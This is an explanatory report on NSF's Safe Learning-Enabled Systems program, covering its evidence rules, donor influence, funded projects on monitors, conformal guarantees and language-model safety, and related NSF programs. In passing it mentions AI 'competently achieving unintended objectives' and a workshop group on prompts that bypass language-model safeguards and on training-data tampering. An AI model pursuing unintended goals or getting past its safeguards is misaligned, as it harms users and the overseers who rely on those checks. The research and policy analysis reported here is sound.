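For its technique, the team stages 999 encounters in varied weather and records each sensor's largest overestimate of the gap in each encounter. If a sensor misses a pedestrian, that counts as an unlimited overestimate. Suppose the largest overestimate by either sensor is 1.5 meters. By the conformal argument, each sensor then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of overestimating the gap by more than 1.5 meters in a new encounter.

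The team can now calculate when the monitor must brake:

| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance, 8² / (2 × 4) | 8.0 m |
| Travel between checks, at ten checks a second | 0.8 m |
| Travel in the quarter second before the brakes take hold | 2.0 m |
| Sensor error | 1.5 m |
| Total | 12.3 m |

A short proof shows that a monitor that brakes whenever the estimated gap is 13 meters or less will stop the shuttle in time, as long as the assumptions hold and at least one sensor stays within its error limit.

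The validation plan covered how applicants would test whether their technique delivers the promised safety. NSF asked for simulation, prototyping and integration with actual systems, which could be small-scale. A Synergy project also had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system, so the team plans to drive the shuttle at dummies on a test track.

These tests could not confirm the headline figure directly. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would need about three million encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. At 200 encounters a day, that would take 41 years. Track tests are more useful for checking the assumptions behind the figure, such as whether the brakes work as well on wet leaves as the calculation requires and whether fog that blocks the camera's view also affects the radar.

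Reviewers judged the four sections in addition to applying NSF's usual criteria of intellectual merit and broader impacts. They also had to consider whether the work went beyond one problem, because NSF wanted general principles that would apply to state-of-the-art learning systems. The shuttle team would need to show that its method could also help other systems, such as a delivery robot or a powered wheelchair.

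### What counted as evidence

NSF required "rigorous evidence" for any claim that a system met its safety specification. Applicants could support their analysis with experiments, a mathematical proof or both. The shuttle project uses experiments to measure the sensor errors and a proof to show that the braking rule works if those errors stay within limits. A project on a language model could rely on experiments alone if they were systematic and not "ad-hoc".

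If NSF had accepted only proofs, it would have excluded most of the systems it cared about. The verification results of 2026 support its doubt that anyone could verify a learned component for every possible input. But NSF set no minimum level of confidence or maximum failure rate, so one project could offer a proof about a tiny network, another could offer a statistical estimate for a large one, and both could call their evidence rigorous. A single threshold would hardly have suited everything from medical software to drones, so reviewers had to decide what was good enough in each case.

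Researchers funded by SLES met other AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 and found limits in every kind of safety evidence. Besides the familiar weaknesses of proofs and statistical guarantees, the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that tests lack good measures of coverage, and that monitors on deployed systems have no correct answers to compare their readings with.

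Participants also found it difficult to combine a statistical guarantee for a learned component with conventional proofs about the software around it, as the shuttle team is trying to do. NSF had asked for test environments that were "appropriately pessimistic", but participants warned that a system designed around exaggerated worst cases could be less safe. For example, a shuttle that brakes hard for every shadow may injure its passengers.

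### What was out of scope

NSF rejected projects that applied existing machine learning without addressing safety concerns such as robustness, rare but extreme failures or changing conditions. Projects on learning-enabled systems also had to focus on the safety of those systems. These rules made it harder to relabel ordinary machine learning work as safety research.

NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving performance on standard measures such as accuracy. If the shuttle team proposed only a larger camera network that missed fewer pedestrians, the shuttle would probably be safer, but the team would know no more about when it fails.

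*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the online forum LessWrong, interpreted this rule more broadly, as excluding research with large "capabilities externalities", meaning side effects that make AI more powerful. One commenter replied that the rule excluded only work that made a system safer just by improving its performance on standard tests. On this reading, a project could still qualify if it gave a model greater awareness of its own situation, or if its insights were more useful for building powerful AI than for making AI safe.

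The wording supports the commenter, because NSF asked whether a project was designed to improve safety but did not ask whether its results might also speed up AI development. That omission matters little for a shuttle, but it is a serious gap for anyone who thinks the main danger comes from AI becoming more capable.

The solicitation also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, without giving a reason. NSF may have left it out because it already funded such work elsewhere. NSF division director Michael Littman told Federal News Network that the agency had set up many other programs for particular problems in AI and computer security.

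Safety and security are hard to separate in practice. For example, a proof that no small change to an image will alter a network's answer covers both random noise and deliberate attacks. Participants at the 2025 workshop identified resilience to adversaries as one of three broad meanings of safety, and one of the four working groups dealt entirely with attacks and defenses. That group discussed prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards and tampering with its training data, and called for more research on attacks against robots and AI agents. AI Forge does cover adversaries, and its goals include AI that is secure in contested environments, according to *All AI News and AI Intelligence*.

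### How NSF defined success

NSF wrote that SLES would succeed if developers of future learning-enabled systems could explain informally why a system can be deployed safely in an unpredictable environment, and support that explanation with rigorous evidence that the system satisfies precise safety specifications.

This test is demanding because it depends on what developers do, not on how many papers the grants produce. The shuttle team could publish a sound method and still contribute nothing to the program's success if no manufacturer used it. The test is also vague because NSF set no date, named no group of developers to examine and gave no baseline. Even if more developers could meet the standard in ten years, it would be hard to tell how much of the change was due to SLES. The longest grants from the second round could run into 2028, so it is still early to judge.

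### The private donors

Part of the money came from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy researches and recommends grants, chiefly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for SLES, a quarter of the planned budget, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, according to Longterm Wiki. According to the LessWrong announcement, the program followed a year of negotiation, and Open Philanthropy's support was essential.

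This kind of arrangement raises the concern that private donors could steer public research. The AI safety community has strong roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a 2024 study in which Ahmed and colleagues observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that close networks and shared jargon helped the community gain influence, and that it had a large effect on policy for its size. They also found that its members risked all thinking alike. The study covered the community in general, so it is only indirect evidence about SLES.

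Under its rules, NSF ran the review and made every award decision, while the donors could only observe. They could see proposals, summaries of panel discussions, and reviews without the reviewers' names. Employees of the two donor organizations could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Grant recipients had to acknowledge the donors' money in their publications.

The donors also received information from the projects' annual and final reports. This gave them an unusually good view of the field, including unpublished ideas in proposals. An applicant who hoped for direct funding from Open Philanthropy later might have written the proposal to appeal to it, and rules about who makes the decision can't prevent that.

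The choice of subject is harder to protect from donors' influence than the choice of projects. The U.S. Code's *General authority of Foundation* lets NSF use donated money if the donor gives it "without restriction" beyond serving NSF's general purposes, with an exception for certain prize competitions. Read literally, this would stop a donor from reserving a gift for AI safety. But a donor can discuss a possible program with NSF for a year and then give money once it looks attractive. If the $20 million included the donors' $5 million, their gift helped direct $15 million of public money to their chosen priority.

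Parts of the solicitation suggest that the donors' interests shaped it. Its list of unsafe behaviors includes "competently achieving unintended objectives," a central concern of people who worry about advanced AI. It also invites work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models. But NSF's own program directors could have chosen both topics on their merits, and most of the document describes familiar engineering problems. Federal News Network likewise described the program as an attempt to apply to software the safety principles learned from building bridges and airplanes.

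The choice of investigators is better evidence that a small community did not capture the program. Most of them came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*. The report also gives a reason for public funding that does not depend on the donors' views. Companies give safety less priority because they find it hard to profit from, and government can fund the research that the market neglects. The donors probably influenced NSF's decision to fund AI safety in 2023, but the available evidence does not suggest that they chose who received the money.

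### Did anything replace it?

NSF has archived the solicitation and the program's page, and the page lists no successor, so the January 2024 deadline was the last chance to apply. Participants in the 2025 workshop argued for another research program focused on AI safety, which they thought would bring together specialists in formal methods, machine learning theory, large AI models and human interaction with AI.

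By October 2026, NSF had not announced a direct replacement. In August it offered $1.5 billion through a dozen new calls for foundational research. FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* lists computing systems among the subjects but does not mention a program for AI safety. A project like the shuttle might still fit one of these calls, but it would probably compete with many other kinds of computing research.

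In September 2026, NSF also invited proposals on AI for robots and other physical systems through its X-Labs initiative. The systems resemble many of those in SLES, but a selected team can receive up to $1.5 million for the first nine to twelve months, as much as the largest SLES grant provided over four years. After that, it can receive up to $50 million a year. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call* reports that reviewers will consider the team's qualifications and structure and the clarity of its mission and intended outcomes. The article mentions no requirement for evidence of safety like the one in SLES.

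AI Forge is closer to SLES in subject because its goals also include AI that is reliable in high-stakes settings and understandable to its operators. But its research challenges come from national security, and it will fund projects through a forum instead of NSF's ordinary grant competitions.

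## What research did the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program pay for?

Most of the research that SLES paid for concerns robots and vehicles. In October 2023, NSF announced a first round of 11 projects worth $10.9 million, and at least three more projects followed in 2024. Eight of these 14 deal mainly with robots or vehicles, three with models that generate text or other sequences, and one with power grids. The other two develop general-purpose learning methods.

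### Two rounds of awards

NSF had planned to fund about nine projects a year, so the first round was slightly larger than expected. The average project received about $990,000. NSF's announcement did not break the total down by project, but the size limits suggest that at least three of the 11 were Synergy projects. Eleven Foundation grants at the $800,000 maximum would total only $8.8 million, and replacing one with a Synergy grant could add at most $700,000.

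The program funded two University of Pennsylvania projects. One was on reinforcement learning, according to Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. The other, with Berkeley, was in the Foundation category, according to Mallon's companion article. Partner universities split the money. Augusta University's share of its project with Nebraska is $270,913 over three years, according to the university's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

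In the second round, the University of Illinois won $800,000 for research on large language models (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*). Georgia Tech received $400,000 for its part of a project with Cornell (Georgia Tech, *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*). The third project, at Purdue, appears in *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* on CPS-VO, an online network for research on computer-controlled physical systems. NSF had planned for up to nine awards in this round too, so there were probably others, which could change the balance between subjects.

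The table gives the kind of evidence that each project's description emphasizes. Many of the projects combine several kinds.

| Institutions | Round | Subject | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 2023 | Self-driving cars and home robots | Runtime monitoring |
| Illinois, South Carolina | 2023 | Aircraft and ground vehicles | Runtime monitoring with a verified fallback |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | 2023 | Systems that navigate unknown places | Proof and runtime monitoring |
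| Pennsylvania | 2023 | Robots that learn by trial and error | Statistical guarantee |
| Nebraska, Augusta | 2023 | Self-driving vehicles and robots | Proof |
| Virginia | 2023 | Self-driving vehicles | Stress testing |
| Cornell, Georgia Tech | 2024 | Robotic cars | Runtime monitoring |
| Purdue | 2024 | Self-driving vehicles | Stress testing |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | 2023 | Power systems | Stress testing |
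| Harvard | 2023 | Generative AI | Proof |
| UCLA, Illinois | 2023 | Generated sequences | Proof |
| Illinois | 2024 | Large language models | Statistical measurement |
| Wisconsin | 2023 | Learning systems in general | Runtime monitoring |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | 2023 | Reinforcement learning in general | Proof and experiments |

### A fallback for the whole vehicle

The Illinois and South Carolina project, "Data-enabled Simplex", builds on the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor takes control away from a learned controller when a limit is near. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) presents a version with two complete software chains, each of which perceives the surroundings, plans a path and steers the vehicle.

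The unverified high-performance chain contains the learned components and uses data from every sensor. The high-assurance chain uses only the most reliable sensors and picks the path whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. The monitor switches to the high-assurance chain when the vehicle and the obstacles around it approach the edge of a "safety tube", a region that the engineers calculate in advance. The high-performance chain continues to collect data and learn after the switch, which gives it time to recover.

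The size of the tube depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small drone flies down the middle of a corridor whose walls are 3 meters away on either side. The fallback can stop any sideways drift within 1.2 meters, and the drone's estimate of its position may be wrong by 0.3 meters. The monitor must then switch before the estimated drift reaches

3 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.5 meters

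If gusts double the distance the fallback needs, the limit shrinks to 0.3 meters and the learned controller will hardly ever fly the drone. Improving the fallback therefore makes the drone more useful as well as safer.

As in any Simplex design, the safety argument depends on the monitor having accurate obstacle positions. The monitor gets those positions from the high-assurance chain's own perception component, and Hovakimyan and colleagues want that component to report how uncertain its map is. This helps if the map puts a wall in slightly the wrong place, but much less if it leaves out a cable altogether.

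By February 2025, the team had listed seven published or accepted papers. Their subjects include controlling a four-rotor drone in strong wind and the overconfidence of the maps that robots build. But papers on the tubes and on reliable estimates of perceptual uncertainty, the two parts that matter most to the safety claim, were still in preparation. The team's presentation contained no test results, so it supports the logic of the design but doesn't show that the design works on a vehicle.

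Pennsylvania and Berkeley also combine design before release with monitoring afterward. According to GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, engineers first design a system to withstand "known unknowns", the uncertainties they can list in advance. An automated monitor then watches the system in use, and its records feed back into the design. The researchers want to manage the trade-off between safety and learning explicitly, because a robot that avoids every unfamiliar situation stays safe but never collects data about such situations.

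### Guarantees for a robot that is still learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more. NSF called the lack of safety guarantees a major obstacle for this technique, and two first-round projects try to remove it.

The Pennsylvania project combines reinforcement learning with formal specifications, camera perception and conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound new ones. The project aims to build a framework with both mathematical and empirical guarantees. This requires addressing two weaknesses of the basic conformal method.

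The first is that a robot makes many estimates on each trip. A limit that holds for 95% of individual estimates will almost certainly fail somewhere on a trip with 100 of them if the errors are independent. An engineer could demand more of each estimate. If each one has at most a 0.05% chance of exceeding its limit, the chance that any of the 100 does so is at most

100 × 0.05% = 5%

This holds even if the errors are related, but it takes at least 1,999 calibration scores instead of 19. A method that needs fewer scores treats each whole trip as one case and uses its largest error as the score, as the imaginary shuttle team did with its encounters. The limit then covers an entire new trip with 95% probability.

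The other weakness is harder to fix. Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, but a robot that learns can change which cases it encounters. If it discovers a shortcut through a glass-walled lobby, its camera meets reflections that were rare on the old route, so the recorded errors no longer show how wrong the camera can be. Engineers can freeze the controller and collect new calibration data after each update, or they can restrict how much one update may change the robot's behavior and widen the error limit to match. Either way, the guarantee covers only a controller that changes slowly or not at all, which is narrower than Littman's description of the program as software that stays safe as it adapts.

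Researchers at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State use distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates how likely each possible reward is. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average result of an action, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a delivery robot always loses 10 points on one route. On another, it loses nothing on 99 trips out of 100, but falls down the stairs on the other trip and loses 900 points. The second route has an average loss of only 9 points, so a controller that minimizes the average loss will take it. With distributional estimates, the controller can reject any route with more than a set chance of a fall. However, these estimates are least reliable for rare events, because the robot has seen so few of them.

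In their 2023 announcements, both teams described their aims. The Pennsylvania team also has to run its method on an actual system because its grant is a Synergy award.

### Recognizing unfamiliar data

Wisconsin's researchers are designing algorithms that detect data outside the range a system normally receives. Such data is a problem for nearly all the other projects too. In the braking car, the algorithm could flag camera pictures that fog had made unlike the training pictures, and the monitor could slow the car before the network missed anyone.

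The network's own confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar pictures. A typical classifier gives each possible label a raw score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the raw scores for "pedestrian", "car" and "empty road" are 10, 6 and 6 for a clear picture, and 2, −2 and −2 for a picture of fog. The standard conversion depends only on the differences between scores, and "pedestrian" leads by 4 in both cases, so the network reports about 96% confidence in both. The low raw scores for the second picture might have shown that it was unfamiliar, but the conversion discards that information. Some detectors therefore use the raw scores, or measure how far the network's internal description of a picture is from those of the training pictures.

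The detector then needs a threshold, which engineers often set so that 95% of ordinary pictures pass and 5% cause a false alarm. In the earlier example, a fleet that processes a million pictures a day would have about 50,000 false alarms a day. Even if the detector caught all 20 daily pictures of a pedestrian in dense fog, only one alarm in 2,500 would be real. Drivers or operators would soon ignore the warnings, and a car that braked for each one would be unusable. For half of the alarms to be real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 20 in a million.

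A detector's guarantee also covers only one kind of error. Engineers have plenty of ordinary pictures, so they can put a sound statistical limit on false alarms. They can't do this for missed detections, because they would need a representative sample of everything the car has never seen. They can test the detector on fog, snow and fallen trees, but good results there don't guarantee that it will detect something else, such as a parade float. Research on unfamiliar data can therefore improve the other projects' monitors without giving them the complete coverage that a proof about a physical system offers.

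### Constraints on generated text

Three projects deal with generative models. Researchers at UCLA and Illinois are developing algorithms to verify and enforce safety constraints on models that generate sequences one piece at a time, as language models do with text. NSF hopes the work will reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination and align AI systems with human values.

Some constraints are easy to enforce. For example, a simple program can stop a model from ever printing a particular telephone number by checking each new token and blocking any that would complete the number. This guarantee holds for every prompt and doesn't require anyone to verify the model.

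A rule about the whole text is harder. Suppose that an answer to a medical question must end with advice to see a doctor, within a fixed length. If the program waits until the last sentence, there may be no room left, or the advice may contradict everything before it. So the program should choose each token with the ending in mind. By the rules of probability, the right weight for a candidate token is

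weight = (model's probability of the token) × (chance that the finished text will then meet the rule)

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the chance of meeting the rule is 0.1 after the first token and 0.9 after the second, both tokens have a weight of 0.09, so the program should pick each half the time.

The second factor takes a lot of computation to calculate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10^94 possible continuations. A program can approximate the factor with a smaller, simpler model and still keep the guarantee, as long as a separate, exact check blocks every token that would make the rule impossible to meet. Errors in the approximation then make the text clumsier, but it still follows the rule.

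All of this works for rules that a program can test. "Contains advice to see a doctor" is close to such a rule if the wording is fixed. But a program can't directly test whether text "does not discriminate," so a guarantee of that would depend on a second model's classification, which can be wrong. Harvard's project seeks mathematical assurances that a system like ChatGPT will not stray from its intended behavior. It has the same difficulty, because someone has to define the intended behavior before anything can be proved about it.

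Zhao and Zhang, who lead the second-round Illinois project, are trying to measure a language model's unsafe answers automatically. They told Adams that existing measures often depend on people labelling the answers, which takes time and gives results that vary from person to person. They want a language model to recognize unfamiliar situations, answer similar questions consistently and avoid false or misleading statements.

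Their measures use the theory of optimal transport, which defines the distance between two distributions as the least work needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a drug dose many times in each of two wordings. The first wording produces "10 mg" in 80% of the answers and "20 mg" in 20%. The second produces each answer half the time. Turning the first set into the second means moving 30% of the answers by 10 mg, so the distance is 0.3 × 10 = 3 mg. If the answers had been 10 mg and 11 mg, the distance would be only 0.3 mg. The distance depends on both how much the answers differ and how often. For ordinary sentences, researchers must first decide how to measure the difference between two meanings, and the quality of the result depends on that decision.

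A chatbot that always recommends the same fatal dose has a distance of zero, so consistent answers can still be wrong. Zhao and Zhang therefore also plan to compare answers with documents retrieved from the internet, though part of the problem then becomes choosing correct documents. When their measures reveal unsafe behavior, they plan to retrain open models and correct closed ones through repeated prompting. They will test the methods in LMFlow, an open-source toolkit for language models. The methods could give developers useful warnings, but they would not guarantee that an answer is safe.

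### Searching for failures

Virginia's CRASH project uses reinforcement learning to attack existing self-driving software in simulation. The learning program controls the surrounding traffic and earns a reward for causing failures, within limits that keep the scenarios realistic. The researchers then improve the software so the same failure doesn't recur. SLES excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, but CRASH uses its adversary as a tool to test for rare accidents.

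A search like this finds failures far more quickly than ordinary driving, but it does not show how often they happen on real roads. Suppose the software crashes the car in 40% of simulated cases where a cyclist swerves out from behind a truck, and a real car meets this situation once in a million encounters. The scenario then causes 0.4 crashes per million encounters. The search supplies the 40%, but the one in a million has to come from traffic data. Fixing the failure may also create another, since software that brakes earlier for the cyclist may brake for no reason elsewhere.

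Purdue's project adds white-box testing, which looks inside each module of a system to find the cause of a failure. A self-driving car runs several modules in sequence, and a crash may begin when one detects a pedestrian late, predicts her path poorly or plans a route that leaves too little room. Once engineers locate the fault, they can repair that module. Virginia Tech and Berkeley plan to apply stress tests to power systems, where a rare event such as an extreme heat wave can push demand and equipment beyond anything in the training data.

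Researchers at Nebraska and Augusta plan to develop a new language, probabilistic star temporal logic, for specifying how an uncertain system must behave over time, along with tools to verify neural networks against those specifications. A specification might require a car to start braking within half a second whenever a pedestrian comes within 20 meters. The tools should give both a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure of safety. The number would distinguish a car that stops 5 meters from a pedestrian from one that stops 5 centimeters away, even though both pass a rule against collisions.

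### How well do the projects meet NSF's own test?

The projects on monitors and fallbacks come closest to NSF's goal of an informal explanation of safety backed by rigorous evidence. A regulator or a passenger can understand that a simpler, verified system takes over before the drone gets into trouble, and engineers can support that explanation with a proof. For generative models, the funded research provides guarantees about narrow rules and measurements of broader qualities, but no comparable explanation of a whole chatbot's safety.

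This difference reflects the program's origins. In *Science of Safe AI*, the report on the February 2025 workshop, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write that SLES was prompted by the need for robots and other autonomous machines to operate safely, and that safety is less well defined for chatbots and clinical advice. NSF's examples of high-stakes fields included medicine, finance and criminal justice, but none of the 14 projects centers on any of them. Medicine would have been a hard test of the program's ideas. Alur and colleagues point out that each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data, and that statisticians lack good ways to evaluate a medical model that retrains as new records arrive.

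The projects will also be hard to compare because they use different tests. Nebraska and Augusta plan to use F1Tenth, a set of small autonomous cars with a matching simulator. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) describes plans to test the Cornell and Georgia Tech methods with robotic cars in a scaled-down city and with people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The learning method is meant to settle on a solution within a time the designers set in advance, which matters when a car must adapt before the next junction. Small cars are a sensible place to start because they have real sensor noise and delays, and crashing them costs little. But if one team reports fewer collisions in its model city than another reports on its race track, that won't show which method is better.

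Workshop participants recognized this problem and proposed competitions or shared benchmarks for a variety of safety problems. They also asked whether research groups could build simulators for robots and AI agents that others could use without owning the same machines. NSF could have included a common test in the program from the start, as the organizers of the verification competition do for neural networks. That would have made it easier to judge what the funding achieved, but it might have steered every team toward the same few tasks.

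The workshop was also the program's meeting of principal investigators, who presented posters there, according to ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. The resulting report sets a research agenda and does not evaluate the individual projects. NSF's definition of success requires that a developer has used the research to justify putting a system into service. Neither the report nor the presentations on Data-enabled Simplex and the Cornell and Georgia Tech project describe a developer who has done so.

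Augusta's grant runs until the end of November 2026, so its final report and public summary are due by the end of March 2027. The Purdue and Georgia Tech grants run until September 2027, so their reports are due in January 2028 unless NSF extends the work. The most informative evidence will be whether a manufacturer or another laboratory can reproduce a guarantee on a machine the original team did not build.

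## Which other NSF programs fund formal methods or accountable AI?

NSF was already funding research on mathematical proof and fair AI when it created SLES. By October 2026, it had closed several of its programs in these areas or merged them into larger ones, so most researchers now have to apply through general calls for computing research.

### Formal Methods in the Field

Formal Methods in the Field, which began around 2018, paired specialists in mathematical proof with researchers in another area of computing. NSF explained that the two groups worked largely apart. As a result, many practical systems lacked basic guarantees of correctness, and many formal methods relied on assumptions that real systems did not meet, such as a proof about braking that assumes a dry road.

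The program's last solicitation, NSF 24-509, offered $10.5 million a year in three tracks.

| Track | Purpose | Maximum award | Maximum length | Awards expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance both formal methods and another field | $1,000,000 | Four years | 9 |
| Transition to practice | Turn a successful prototype into a tool that others can use | $150,000 | Two years | 7 |
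| Education | Develop courses in formal methods | $250,000 | Three years | 2 |

If every award reached its maximum, research projects would take about 85% of the money. NSF had raised the limit for these projects from the $750,000 allowed in its 2018 solicitation.

Each research team needed at least one leader from formal methods and one from the other field. The team had to describe its contributions to both fields in a separate section and provide a plan for working together throughout the project. It also had to explain how it would evaluate the method's scope, trade-offs and limitations.

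Suppose a verification specialist and a roboticist want to prove that a warehouse robot never enters an aisle where someone is working. If existing software could produce the proof, the project would be out of scope because it would not advance formal methods. A new theory tested only on an imaginary grid of aisles would not qualify either, because NSF required a realistic problem. The team would have a stronger case if the specialist had to develop a new way of reasoning about people who step out from behind shelves in real warehouses, and if the resulting proofs changed how the roboticist designed the robot's route planner.

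The rule on security was looser than the one in SLES. NSF accepted security research as part of a broader effort to make a system correct and reliable, but rejected projects aimed at particular attacks. A proof that small changes to an image cannot change a neural network's output could therefore qualify, but a defense against attacks that put stickers on stop signs probably could not.

The transition track came closer than SLES to requiring practical use. Applicants had to name a community or organization that would adopt the tool early, and set milestones for a working system. But $150,000 over two years is little money for making research software reliable enough for a manufacturer to use.

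NSF has archived the solicitation, whose last listed deadline was February 17, 2026. NSF and the Department of Energy jointly run a narrower program, *Correctness for Scientific Computing Systems*, which offered $18 million in total and had a deadline of August 11, 2026. It covers the software that scientists use for simulations and other calculations, so a team working on a self-driving shuttle would be a poor fit.

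### AI that writes mathematical proofs

NSF's AI, Formal Methods, and Mathematical Reasoning program (AIMing) began in 2024 and funds research that combines AI with software for stating and checking proofs. Its main purpose is mathematical discovery, but the tools could also lower the cost of verifying safety-critical software.

Part of this research is on translating ordinary mathematical language into statements that a proof checker can read. Safety engineers have a similar problem when they turn safety requirements into formal specifications. Suppose an AI system translates "the shuttle stops before it reaches the pedestrian" as "the final gap is at least zero". The checker could accept a correct proof of that statement, even though a gap of zero means the shuttle is touching the pedestrian. Better translation tools would help engineers write specifications faster, but engineers would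 still have to check the specifications.

### Cyber-Physical Systems

NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems program supported research on safe autonomy for years before SLES. Cyber-physical systems, such as cars, power grids and insulin pumps, combine computing with physical machinery. Like SLES, the program drew on control theory and formal methods, but it also covered machines with no learned component.

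One of its large projects, VeHICaL, led by the University of California, Berkeley, studied the verification of vehicles that share control with a human driver. The project helped pay for Scenic, a programming language for describing road scenes. An engineer can write a short program describing, for example, one car partly hidden behind another, and a simulator then generates many pictures that fit the description. Scenic's developers found that a network for detecting cars did poorly when cars overlapped, and that adding generated pictures of overlapping cars to the training data improved its results on such scenes. This is evidence that a formal description can help find and correct a specific weakness, although it does not prove that the network will detect every car.

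Newer NSF awards deal with the assumptions behind such systems. According to one project abstract, engineers traditionally state the conditions under which a machine will be safe, but this becomes difficult when a learned component takes in large amounts of data. Without stated conditions, engineers cannot monitor whether they still hold. Another project aims to measure and control risk in machines that see only part of their surroundings through complex sensors, while keeping the calculations fast enough to use. Both abstracts describe plans, so they don't show whether the methods work.

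The program no longer has its own solicitation. In July 2025, NSF merged it into a general call for computing research, where it continues as one of 11 subjects.

### Fairness in AI and Amazon's role

In 2019, NSF and Amazon created Fairness in AI, a program that supported research on fairness, transparency and accountability. Each pledged up to $10 million over three years. Those years have passed, so the program is closed to new applicants.

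Fairness needs a precise definition before anyone can test for it, and reasonable definitions can conflict. Suppose a bank uses a program to approve loans for two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 applicants would repay, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the program approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
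| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 50% |

The program is fair by one common definition, because its error rates are identical for the two groups. It is unfair by another, because approval predicts repayment much better in group A than in group B. The program cannot fully meet both definitions while the groups' repayment rates differ, unless it becomes perfectly accurate. People can use mathematics to find this conflict, but they have to decide for themselves which kind of fairness matters more for a loan.

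Amazon had a commercial interest in such decisions because it sold facial recognition software when the program began. Fairness researchers commonly study how this technology's error rates differ across groups. NSF kept Amazon out of the selection of projects, much as it later did with the private donors to SLES.

That separation is usual at NSF. Taxpayers provide the money through Congress, and neither they nor their representatives score proposals. But Amazon differed from an ordinary funder because research findings could affect sales of its products. It also paid for up to half of the program, while Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of SLES.

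As with SLES, keeping the private funder out of the review did less to protect the choice of subject than the choice of projects. A program on fairness may attract many proposals to make facial recognition equally accurate for everyone, and few on whether the police should use it at all. Applicants may also avoid questions that would offend a company whose data they need. But Amazon's money may have paid for research that NSF could not otherwise have afforded. The arrangement was a reasonable way to choose among projects, but a program funded entirely with public money would be better for studying whether companies such as Amazon should sell a product at all.

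### The trustworthy-AI institute

NSF and its partners also funded the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. It was one of seven AI research institutes that NSF announced in 2023, with a combined investment of $140 million. That is an average of $20 million each, as much as NSF planned to spend on SLES over two years.

NSF funds TRAILS with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST doesn't sell AI products, so it doesn't have the conflict of interest that Amazon had. Companies do support some other institutes. IBM, for example, helped fund one that develops AI agents to defend computer networks.

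TRAILS studies what trust in AI consists of, whether existing technical solutions deserve it, and which policies can sustain it. It also uses participatory design, in which people who will be affected by a system help shape it. For the bank's loan program, that could mean asking applicants which errors harm them most before an engineer chooses a definition of fairness. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said the ability to measure trustworthiness was still limited.

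An institute can keep lawyers, social scientists and engineers working together for longer than most small grants can, but it also puts a lot of money into one group's view of the problem. The 2023 announcement describes what TRAILS intended to do, so it is not evidence that the institute's work has made any AI system more trustworthy.

In October 2026, NSF still listed its AI research institutes among the activities it supports. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, a later solicitation, divided the competition into two groups, with awards in the second expected to begin in fiscal year 2025. NSF also offered planning grants for AI test beds, where researchers could test new systems in secure, realistic settings. It presented them as a way to advance safety and security, in line with an October 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

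### Where can a researcher apply now?

For most university teams, the best option is NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), the general call that absorbed Cyber-Physical Systems. It offers up to $280 million a year for 400 to 600 awards. A project can receive up to $1 million over four years, though NSF expects most to cost between $150,000 and $250,000 a year. NSF accepts proposals at any time and sets two target dates a year for applicants who want to be in the next round of reviews.

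The descriptions of the 11 subjects mention verification once, under Software and Hardware Foundations. They do not mention safety or trustworthiness, but several are broad enough to include both. The shuttle team from the SLES example could apply under Cyber-Physical Systems, which covers AI in physical machines. A team studying who is harmed when an algorithm fails could apply under Human-Centered Computing, which covers the "benefits, effects, and risks" of computing. Proposals may combine subjects, so a verification specialist and a roboticist can still work together, though NSF no longer requires them to.

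Fairness researchers also cannot be sure how officials will classify some proposals. FedScoop reports that NSF has sought to prohibit grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to cancel funding it had already awarded. A study of whether a medical program makes more errors for one racial group concerns both accuracy and equity.

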